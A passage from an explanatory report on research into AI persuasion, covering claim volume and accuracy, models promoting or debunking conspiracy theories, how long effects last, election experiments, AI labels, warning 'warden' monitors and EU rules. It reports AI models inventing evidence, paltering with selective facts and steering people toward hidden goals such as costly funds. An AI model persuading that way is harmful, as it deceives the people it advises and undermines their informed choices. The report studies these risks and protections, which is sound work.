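His account does not give the size of the effect, and few people feel strongly about when to exercise. People may argue harder when their money or politics is at stake. The finding seems to clash with the bargaining experiments, where people made worse offers to opponents labelled as AI, but both can be true. A person may feel no duty to be generous to a machine and also see no point in debating with it.

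Fewer objections might also explain part of the AI's lead over the debaters. Recipients in that contest found the slowed AI more human-like, so perhaps they argued with it more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long messages arriving instantly may also leave people less opportunity to think of objections than short, slow ones do.

### Training for persuasion costs accuracy

If information is what persuades people, developers can make a model more persuasive by getting it to supply more. The Levers study tried this with post-training, or further training of a finished model towards a particular behaviour. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had almost no effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had more success when they trained another model to predict, at each point in a conversation, how far a given reply would move the person's opinion. The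 persuader drafted at least 12 replies each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction.

Post-training for persuasion raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The largest gain from post-training was 51 per cent. Size mattered less, as models trained with ten times as much computing power were only 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. A campaign or a fraudster therefore doesn't need the largest model, although models that developers had already trained heavily gained much less from the method, about 0.6 points on average.

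The selecting model used only data on how far opinions had moved, so it did not select for accuracy. Applying this method to open models lowered the proportion of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The instruction to use facts lowered it much more.

| Model | Claims rated accurate, other instructions | Claims rated accurate, told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
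| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

These ratings come from a language model with web search, whose scores correlated at 0.84 with those of the human fact-checkers. It judged 81 per cent of claims accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation and nearly 30 per cent of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across the study.

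The evidence suggests that false claims are a side effect of making many claims, and don't themselves make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make information up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in all three experiments, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the British government institute that helped run the study, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. For example, if a van has 12 good points and an agent's instructions push it to make 25, it will stretch or invent the other 13.

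The trade-off is not inevitable. Imitating persuasive conversations did not increase persuasion, but it raised the share of accurate claims by nearly 5 percentage points.

In the contest with the debaters, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims (R² = 0.89). With 13 groups that difference is not decisive, but it gives no sign that accurate claims had a special advantage. Recipients could not tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as often as true ones were.

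### Conspiracy theories in both directions

If people can't spot false claims, an AI might argue them into false beliefs as easily as out of them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model instructed to promote or debunk the theory, and rated their belief again. Fact-checking classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

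| Model | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when debunking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first two rows show no advantage for the truth, and the results in the last three vary by model. One participant was unsure whether the government controlled people's behaviour with aircraft trails, but their belief rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o endorsed the theory with invented evidence. GPT-4o's standard safeguards made hardly any difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations.

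Truth did have an advantage in the largest changes. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7 per cent that far. Promotion typically persuaded people that a theory might have something in it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon one altogether. Truth also had an advantage in what people were willing to tell others. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it, though nobody actually posted anything. After debunking, the share who said they would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion by Claude or Grok, it rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance.

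Instructing the model to state only accurate information cut the harmful effect by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as strong as before. Explicitly false claims fell from 23 per cent of the promoting model's claims to 6 per cent. Part of the reduction in the harmful effect came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, which lowered belief by 14 points. In these, it often argued against the theory once it began to set out the facts. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of the standard model's effect.

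That remaining effect came largely from true statements. The promoting model chose suggestive facts, left out their context, or placed them side by side so that they implied something false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and checking each statement for accuracy might not catch it. The dealer's agent does this when it mentions the £900 saving on diesel and omits the insurance. David Rand, who worked on both this research and the Levers study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

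Some developers' own safeguards achieve more than the instruction did. GPT-5.2 was told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, but it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Of its claims, 3.6 per cent were false, compared with 41 per cent for Claude, 82 per cent for Grok and 89 per cent for Gemini. Claude, the most accurate of those last three, also raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support the idea that lying more makes a model more persuasive.

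Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points, ending about 6 points below where it had started. This was a favourable test because the correction was immediate, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and included an admission of deceit. Customers misled by a seller's agent will rarely get a correction with any of these features.

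### Whether a false claim is a reason

An agent that argues with accurate facts seems to come closer to persuasion in the strict sense than one that uses guilt or flattery, because it gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. A false claim only seems like a reason to someone who believes it, so an agent that knowingly makes false claims is deceiving people, even if its messages look like arguments. An agent that makes false claims because its instructions reward volume may not be deceiving anyone in the ordinary sense, but it is careless about people's reasons in the way Klenk's account of manipulation describes.

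Even true claims can fail the test if people can't inspect them. A typical 14-minute conversation contains 37 claims, or about one every 23 seconds, and the recipient is also reading and typing replies. People can't check facts at that speed, so they mostly trust the source. This matters less when they can check before acting. The florist can take the service record to a mechanic before she pays, so she has a chance to reject the agent's reasons, but someone persuaded about immigration policy has little occasion to check.

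The persuasive effects in these experiments therefore came from a mixture of reasons and deception. Information-based persuasion can fairly be called reason-giving when the claims are true, the agent has not left out anything that would change the recipient's mind, and the recipient has time to check the claims before the decision takes effect. Few of the conversations in these studies clearly met all three conditions.

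An agent with a good case seems to lose little persuasive power by being honest. The instruction to stick to the truth barely weakened debunking, and invented facts added nothing measurable in the Levers study. The same instruction removed most of the effect of agents promoting conspiracy theories. By the same reasoning, a dealer whose van suits the florist can tell the agent to be accurate and lose very few sales, while a dealer with a bad van could lose many more and so has more reason to leave that instruction out.

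## Do the effects last and change what people do?

Nearly all the persuasive effects described so far were measured in people whom researchers paid to talk to a machine and questioned minutes later. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts these results but doubts that they will matter as much in ordinary life as some people claim.

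### The argument from reach

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. A persuader must first get someone's attention, which is difficult, and then shift a view the person already holds, which he thinks is harder still. In an interview for BBC News Brasil's *Por que impacto da IA em eleições pode estar sendo exagerado*, he said that after sleep, work and housework, people have about four hours a day for entertainment, company and everything they read or watch. A campaign's chatbot competes with all of that, and few people would choose to spend ten of those minutes arguing with a bot about tuition fees. In *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025), Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, said that campaigns will find it very hard to get people to engage with these chatbots at all.

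Those who do engage already have opinions. In an earlier essay, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argued that political views are hard to sway, and that people distrust political messages and avoid or discount information they dislike. He expects them to treat chatbots the same way. He also thinks a ten-point shift means less than it seems to, and compares it to the change in someone who enters a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring wine.

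Ben Tappin argues in the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the number of people a message reaches also matters more than how persuasive it is. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. For example, a video that wins over one viewer in 500 and reaches two million people gains 4,000 supporters. A chatbot that wins over one person in ten is 50 times as persuasive, but it would need 40,000 conversations to gain as many.

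The political scientists Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez reach a similar conclusion in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026). They expect that most people will keep following little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale.

The people who run the experiments agree with much of this. Tappin worked on the Levers study, the petition experiments and the contest with the debaters. David Rand, who worked on the Levers study and on studies of voters, also calls getting people to engage a high bar, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). The disagreement is mainly about how often anyone will get people to engage.

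Simon and the psychologist Sacha Altay also reviewed elections held in 2023 and 2024 and concluded that AI's effects were smaller than many had feared. Those fears centred on AI-generated content such as fake images and audio, so the review offers little evidence about agents that hold conversations.

### How many people reply

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how many people a persuasive chatbot could reach. In their experiments, a Claude chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate, as long as people paid attention to both. They then spent $199.74 advertising the chatbot on Meta's platforms, which produced 55 conversations. When they also offered $1 for taking part, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

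To estimate the cost per vote from these figures, the researchers assumed that the conversations would win over 5 of every 100 people, roughly the effect that remained on one immigration question five weeks after their first experiment.

| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per contact | Estimated cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisements | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisements plus $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
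| Chatbot, paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot's lower estimated cost, which Simon himself quotes as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap, depends on assuming that its effect would carry over from a survey to a real campaign far better than the video's would. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in a real advertising campaign. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. The researchers used the lowest figure for the video but assumed that the chatbot would keep 100 per cent of its effect. At 14 per cent, the video would cost about $7 per vote, far less than any of the chatbot estimates. They chose the low figure because real campaigns often have tiny effects, and they acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. People who came from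 Meta engaged with the chatbot less than paid participants did.

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections had similar response rates. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts from an AI agent, and about 400 people (1.7 per cent) had a conversation with it. The consulting firm Vector Political reported more than 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts (about 1.2 per cent).

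Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said that 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply talk for at least an hour, far longer than participants did in any of the experiments. His firm sells the service, so the figure needs independent confirmation. If it held for Parsi's campaign, 40 to 80 people would have talked for that long. They chose to reply, and some may have supported him already.

The argument that AI persuasion reaches few people is weaker when people start the conversation themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information, which range from 8 to 40 per cent depending on how the survey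 asks. Even 8 per cent is several times the share of people who reply to a campaign's texts.

General assistants aren't normally instructed to win votes, and the CITP researchers found little sign that ChatGPT was trying to. Just before the midterms, 160 users in five states used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT the same election questions with its memory of past chats on and off. It recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. A lean that small, towards views people already hold, is more likely to reinforce opinions than to change them. But a company that wanted to persuade people through its assistant would already have their attention, which Simon thinks a persuader has to win first.

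### Voters in three countries

The most direct evidence on elections comes from experiments that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the design. In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, and the researchers then randomly assigned each of them a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The chatbot was instructed to be respectful and stick to facts, and participants knew it would try to persuade them. They exchanged three rounds of messages, which took about six minutes. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

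| Election | People | Shift among the other side's supporters (0–100 scale) | Switched their stated vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 towards Harris, about 2 towards Trump | 1 in 25 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 | 1 in 10 |

Waldron puts the American shift towards Trump at 1.51 points, while CBS News puts it at 2.3. The shift towards Harris was about four times as large as the effect of the advertisements researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

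A person's support for a candidate can rise without changing their vote. A Trump supporter might rate Harris at 20 before talking to a chatbot and 24 afterwards, and still vote for Trump. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that the chatbots make people feel warmer towards the opponent but don't change their view of their own candidate. The chatbots had more effect in Canada and Poland, perhaps because fewer people there had made up their minds.

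The last column of the table shows what people said they would do if the election were that day. Rand told AFP that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". Even if everyone who said they would switch did so, the number of votes gained would depend on how many people talked to the chatbot. If one in 25 of the people who replied to Parsi's agent had changed their vote, he would have gained 16 votes from 23,000 texts. That could decide a very close local race, but he had little chance of winning his heavily Republican district.

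### What remains months later

Persuasive effects fade, but early follow-ups found that a fair amount remained after a month or more. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that about a third of the effect in the American voter experiment remained after a month. Rand reports that about half remained after a month in the British Levers study. Chen and colleagues questioned 3,412 of their participants again five weeks after their first experiment. On a five-point scale of support for immigrants' access to college aid, the chatbot's effect had fallen from 0.36 to 0.21, and the effect of a three-minute video of a teacher had fallen from 0.35 to 0.20. A little over half of each effect remained, so the chatbot's effect lasted about as well as the video's.

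Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer. In September 2026 they contacted the people who had talked to an AI, a debater, a canvasser or a layperson in their contests, and 2,782 of them rated the same political positions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's persuasive effect | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
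| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI kept about 14 per cent of its effect, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points, but its lead had shrunk too. The data don't show that people forget human arguments faster, because the human persuaders and the AI could each have kept as much as a quarter of their effect.

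About a third of the original participants did not return, and the researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. However, people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a person, and the AI's lead remained after the researchers accounted for the missing people. An effect that lasts for months is also hard to attribute to participants saying what researchers want to hear.

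Opinions seem to drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect halved every month, the AI's 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.01 after ten months. Most people probably return to their old view within weeks, while a few change their minds for good. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies.

Repeated conversations could offset the decay, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest. Suppose each conversation moves someone by *a* points and a share *r* of the total shift survives each month. With one conversation a month, the shift just after each conversation climbs towards:

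*a* / (1 − *r*)

If each monthly conversation adds 4 points and half of the shift survives each month, the shift after successive conversations is 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 points, and it never goes above 8. If a third survives, the limit is 6. Monthly conversations would therefore sustain an effect but not increase it indefinitely.

This assumes that each conversation works as well as the first. The quiz experiments give some reason to doubt that, because people followed Claude's advice less as the quiz went on. Chen and colleagues expect the opposite over longer periods, because people may come to trust and feel attached to a chatbot they use often. None of these studies tested either possibility over months. Repetition also makes it harder to reach people, because a campaign has to win the same person's attention every time.

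Whether persuasion fades matters much less when people decide right after the conversation. A dealer selling a van to a florist needs her to stay convinced only until she pays, and if she changes her mind a month later, she still owns the van. A campaign can likewise send its texts in the last week before an election. Fading is a reason to worry less about lasting changes in public opinion, but it does little to protect people from bad purchases.

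### From attitudes to actions

People can act on a conversation without changing their opinions. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 14,779 British adults and tested whether language models could persuade them to support one of eight real campaigns, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. People who talked with a model were more likely to sign than the control group, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

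The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. With so few conditions, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5 in the first experiment and almost 0.8 in the second, so these results don't show that attitudes and actions are unrelated. But they give no reason to assume that an agent that is good at changing people's minds will be as good at getting them to act.

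The results for individual strategies suggest more clearly that raising support differs from getting signatures. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6. An instruction combining all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7. Every strategy increased signing, and the differences between them were modest.

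Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. A long-time opponent of nuclear weapons can't agree much more strongly, but may never have signed a petition. Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes minds, from mobilisation, which gets sympathetic people to act. Simon's point that existing attitudes are stable is a good reason to expect little persuasion, but not a reason to expect little mobilisation.

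This complicates the reassuring finding that persuasion comes from information. Facts give people reasons they can check, but a series of growing commitments works partly by making it awkward to stop. An agent rewarded in training for signatures or sales, rather than agreement, would have a slight incentive to seek growing commitments.

Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment also measured what people did. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against them, with instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, each of the 2,888 participants could keep a £1 bonus or give any part of it to the charity.

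Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more. The AI's advantage therefore extends to real money in this setting. However, the money was a small bonus that participants had only just received, and the canvassers had to type. These results don't show whether an AI would do as well at asking for £20 a month from someone's own bank account.

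About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0. The conversations had won one donation, but fundraisers who depend on regular gifts would need to ask again.

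All these participants were paid to sit through a conversation. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to influencing behaviour may be getting people to engage at all. On this point, the experiments considerably support Simon's view.

### An experiment that would settle it

A field experiment during a real campaign could measure reach, persuasion and decay together, but it would need a very large sample because very few people reply to texts. Researchers would text one random group of voters, leave another alone, and compare how the two groups vote. If 1.7 per cent of those texted have a conversation and it changes the vote of 10 in 100 of them, the average effect on everyone texted is only 0.17 percentage points. Detecting an effect that small reliably would take about 1.4 million voters in each group.

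A better design would wait for people's first reply, then randomly assign them to an agent that argues for the candidate or one that discusses something neutral, so that both groups consist of people willing to talk. With Vector's 35,000 conversations split evenly, this design could detect a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying that difference by the reply rate would give the effect on everyone who received a text.

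American states record who voted but not which candidate they chose, so the researchers could take turnout from public records but would have to ask people whom they voted for. A third group could have several conversations over the campaign, to test whether repetition offsets the decay of the effect, and a survey six months later could measure how much of the effect remained.

If a persuasive conversation won over two more people in a hundred than a neutral one, a campaign with Vector's reply rate would gain about 24 votes for every 100,000 texts, which would support Simon's doubts for most elections. If the effect were ten in a hundred and lasted until polling day, the campaign would gain about 120 votes, and texts are cheap enough that many campaigns would want those votes.

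## Which protections work

People who talk to a persuasive agent rarely notice its false claims or hidden aims. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will therefore depend more on the people who build and deploy it than on its audiences. Other researchers have tried to help audiences with labels, live warnings and agents that are harder to persuade. The European Union has banned the worst cases of AI persuasion.

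The dealer's diesel message is a hard test for any of these protections, because it is truthful about the florist's saving on fuel but leaves out a larger rise in her insurance.

### Labelling a message as AI-made

AI labels are meant to make people read a message more critically by telling them a machine wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each person read a language model's message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had written it, and did not tell the third who wrote it.

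Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. It rose 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0) and 1.0 point less than with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). Nearly 95 per cent of people who saw the AI label believed it. Without a label, 39 per cent thought a person had written the message and 31 per cent thought an AI had.

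The experiment had no control group that read nothing, but that does not affect the comparison between labels. The wording is a bigger limitation, because "Expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" is closer to a recommendation than a warning, and a plainer label might have had more effect. The researchers also chose policies on which few people have firm views, and corrected factual errors in the messages by hand.

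Earlier findings were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another, the label made the source seem less competent but did not change whether people meant to use its advice. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message are a poor guide to how much it persuades them.

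Labels do work on images. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, a label on a post with an AI-generated image reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and reduced willingness to share it by less. Labels probably work better on images than on written arguments because a photograph persuades by seeming to record an event, and the label removes that impression. The strength of an argument, such as the case for paying student athletes, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

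An AI label protects people from being deceived about what they are dealing with. It can also change how they behave, as in the bargaining experiments where players offered less to opponents labelled as AI. There is little evidence that it makes people more likely to resist an argument.

### Disclosing who pays

The cheap-talk model suggests that the florist should care more about an adviser's stake than about whether it is a machine. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested disclosure of a stake with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. Software had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

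| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows the average share of correct answers among the books each person named as promoted. People who noticed no promotion count as zero.

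People who saw both the warning and the labels chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often, but given the margins of error, the true reduction could be anything from nothing to about 12 points. More than half of the people who knew the chatbot was promoting certain books still chose one of them.

Participants may have had little reason to avoid the sponsored books, because the sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book was on average as good as any other, and a poor choice had almost no consequences. A "Sponsored" label on a £7,000 van might get more attention. But the labels may also not have sunk in. Participants could swap their book for $1, and about a third kept it, whichever version they had seen. When the researchers then explained the persuasion and revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions,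 including the one with labels.

The chatbot that concealed its aim sold far fewer sponsored books than the one that labelled its promotions. Honest sellers therefore have little reason to oppose a labelling rule, but the rule also gives buyers little protection, because the labelled promotions sold more.

### A second model that watches the conversation

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tried warnings that respond to the conversation, unlike a label, which stays the same whatever the agent writes. Their "warden" is a second language model that reads each of the agent's messages and either sends the user a private note or stays silent. It cannot block anything or see the agent's hidden reasoning.

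In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser. They chose which candidate to hire, how much access to their files to give a coding assistant, which strategy to pitch to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the four decisions, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as steering people to a worse fund that paid the broker a high fee.

People's decisions matched the adviser's hidden goal 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The 65.4 per cent figure overstates the steering, because some people would have chosen the weaker candidate or the bolder strategy anyway, so the 35-point difference is better evidence. The warden helped most with the investment decision, where it cut the adviser's success by 45 points. The 19-point cut in the hiring decision could be due to chance.

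The warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser it watched. In simulations where language models also played the users, advisers achieved their hidden goals in 34.7 per cent of conversations without a warden, 13.5 per cent with a weak warden, and 10.8 per cent with a warden as capable as the adviser. These results are encouraging for the use of small, cheap models to watch powerful ones, although the simulated users did not reliably predict how people decided.

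The warden's main drawback is false alarms. When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 points less often. In the hiring decision, the warden tended to mistake ordinary discussion of the candidates' trade-offs for steering.

How much this matters depends on how common manipulation is. If 50 conversations in 1,000 involved a manipulative adviser, the warden would prevent about 18 bad decisions (35 per cent of 50) and spoil about 82 good ones (8.6 per cent of 950). The two numbers would be equal if about one conversation in five were manipulative. This comparison overstates the warden's harm because it counts every mistake alike. People who refused the honest coding assistant usually offered it a narrower alternative, such as a single file, while a bad investment can be expensive. The 8.6 per cent figure is also a rough estimate from a small study. Still, these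 figures support using a warden with unfamiliar sellers rather than leaving it on all day.

Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that points out and explains a chatbot's manipulative tactics. In their experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from an agent with a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a tag on each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and a click highlighted the phrase, named the tactic and described the aim it might serve.

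Belief in the claim the agent was pushing rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without the interface and by 3.3 with it. No group saw only the opening notice, so that blunt warning may account for most of the difference. Every agent was manipulative, so the experiment also couldn't measure false alarms.

The agent chose its tactic before writing each reply, and the software passed that choice to the interface. No real user would have this information. When the team had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49. The warden, however, was effective with only the text, probably because it is easier to notice that an adviser keeps pushing one option than to name the tactic in a particular sentence.

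Even with warning tags on screen, people rarely questioned the agent. Forty per cent of their messages showed no resistance, 1 per cent asked for sources or proof, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the agent's motives. The interface also lowered people's opinion of the agent's ethics and intentions more than it lowered their willingness to follow its advice.

### A firmer agent on the receiving end

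The florist might instead send her own agent to deal with sellers. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) measured how much the outcome depends on the agent asking for money and how much on the agent holding it. In each game, one language model held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, while another tried to raise money from it for a cause. Fifteen models played each other in both roles, in a total of 1,049 games.

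If a holder gives away $60 in a single game, we can't tell whether the asker was persuasive or the holder was soft. A tournament helps separate the two because every holder faces the same askers. The identity of the holder explained 47 per cent of the variation in how much changed hands, and the identity of the asker explained 2 per cent. Three holders that gave away almost nothing and two models that the researchers had trained to persuade widened this gap. Without those five, the figures were 22 and 4 per cent, so the holder still explained about five times as much of the variation.

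Changing the appeal made no real difference. Askers raised 19.8 per cent of the money when they pleaded for one person and 22.0 per cent when they pleaded for a group. Holders' results varied mostly with how they answered the first request. Those whose first gift was $5 or less went on to lose everything in 4 per cent of games, compared with 95 per cent for those whose first gift was more than $50.

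Training could create or remove this firmness. The researchers trained a small model on 842 replies from two of the firmest holders, all from games in which the asker got nothing. Its losses fell from 95 per cent of the money to 1 per cent. They also trained a different model on 8,000 conversations in which it played the persuader, and its losses as a holder rose from 12 to 84 per cent. A company that trains its agent to sell could therefore make it easy to exploit when it buys. Ordinary safety tests would miss this because they check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a request for money looks harmless. Trying about 20 opening requests on the agent gave a good idea of how much it would lose.

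These results concern only models, so they don't show that people taught to refuse the first request would be as hard to persuade. The game also favors refusal, because the holder gets nothing in return for its money. An agent that refused everything would score perfectly here but would also turn down a bargain on a van. The askers could not lie, offer evidence or make binding promises, all of which might give them more influence. Testing an agent before relying on it is sensible, especially since the people with weaker agents in *Project Deal* did not notice their worse prices.

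### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from one of Germany's regulators. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
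2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if no one intended the manipulation. The guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or because those techniques earn rewards in training, as with the dealer's agent that learned to mention funerals. Under the guidelines, a person can also be manipulated while aware of the attempt, so an obvious guilt trip can still count.

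The fourth condition excludes most sales talk because the harm must be significant, whether it is physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. They can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is more. The guidelines' examples are severe, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm or one that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. Under *Recital 29* of the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

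National authorities enforce the ban, on their own initiative or after a complaint. Complaints work poorly against hidden influence, because victims have to notice it first. In the book experiment, only 15 per cent of people noticed any steering when the chatbot hid its aim. The Commission also says a visible notice that a chatbot is an AI can reduce deception, though it concedes in a footnote that some techniques may still distort people's behaviour.

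Other laws overlap with the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that data protection law and the Digital Services Act already regulate manipulation that uses personal data or happens on online platforms.

### Rules the companies set themselves

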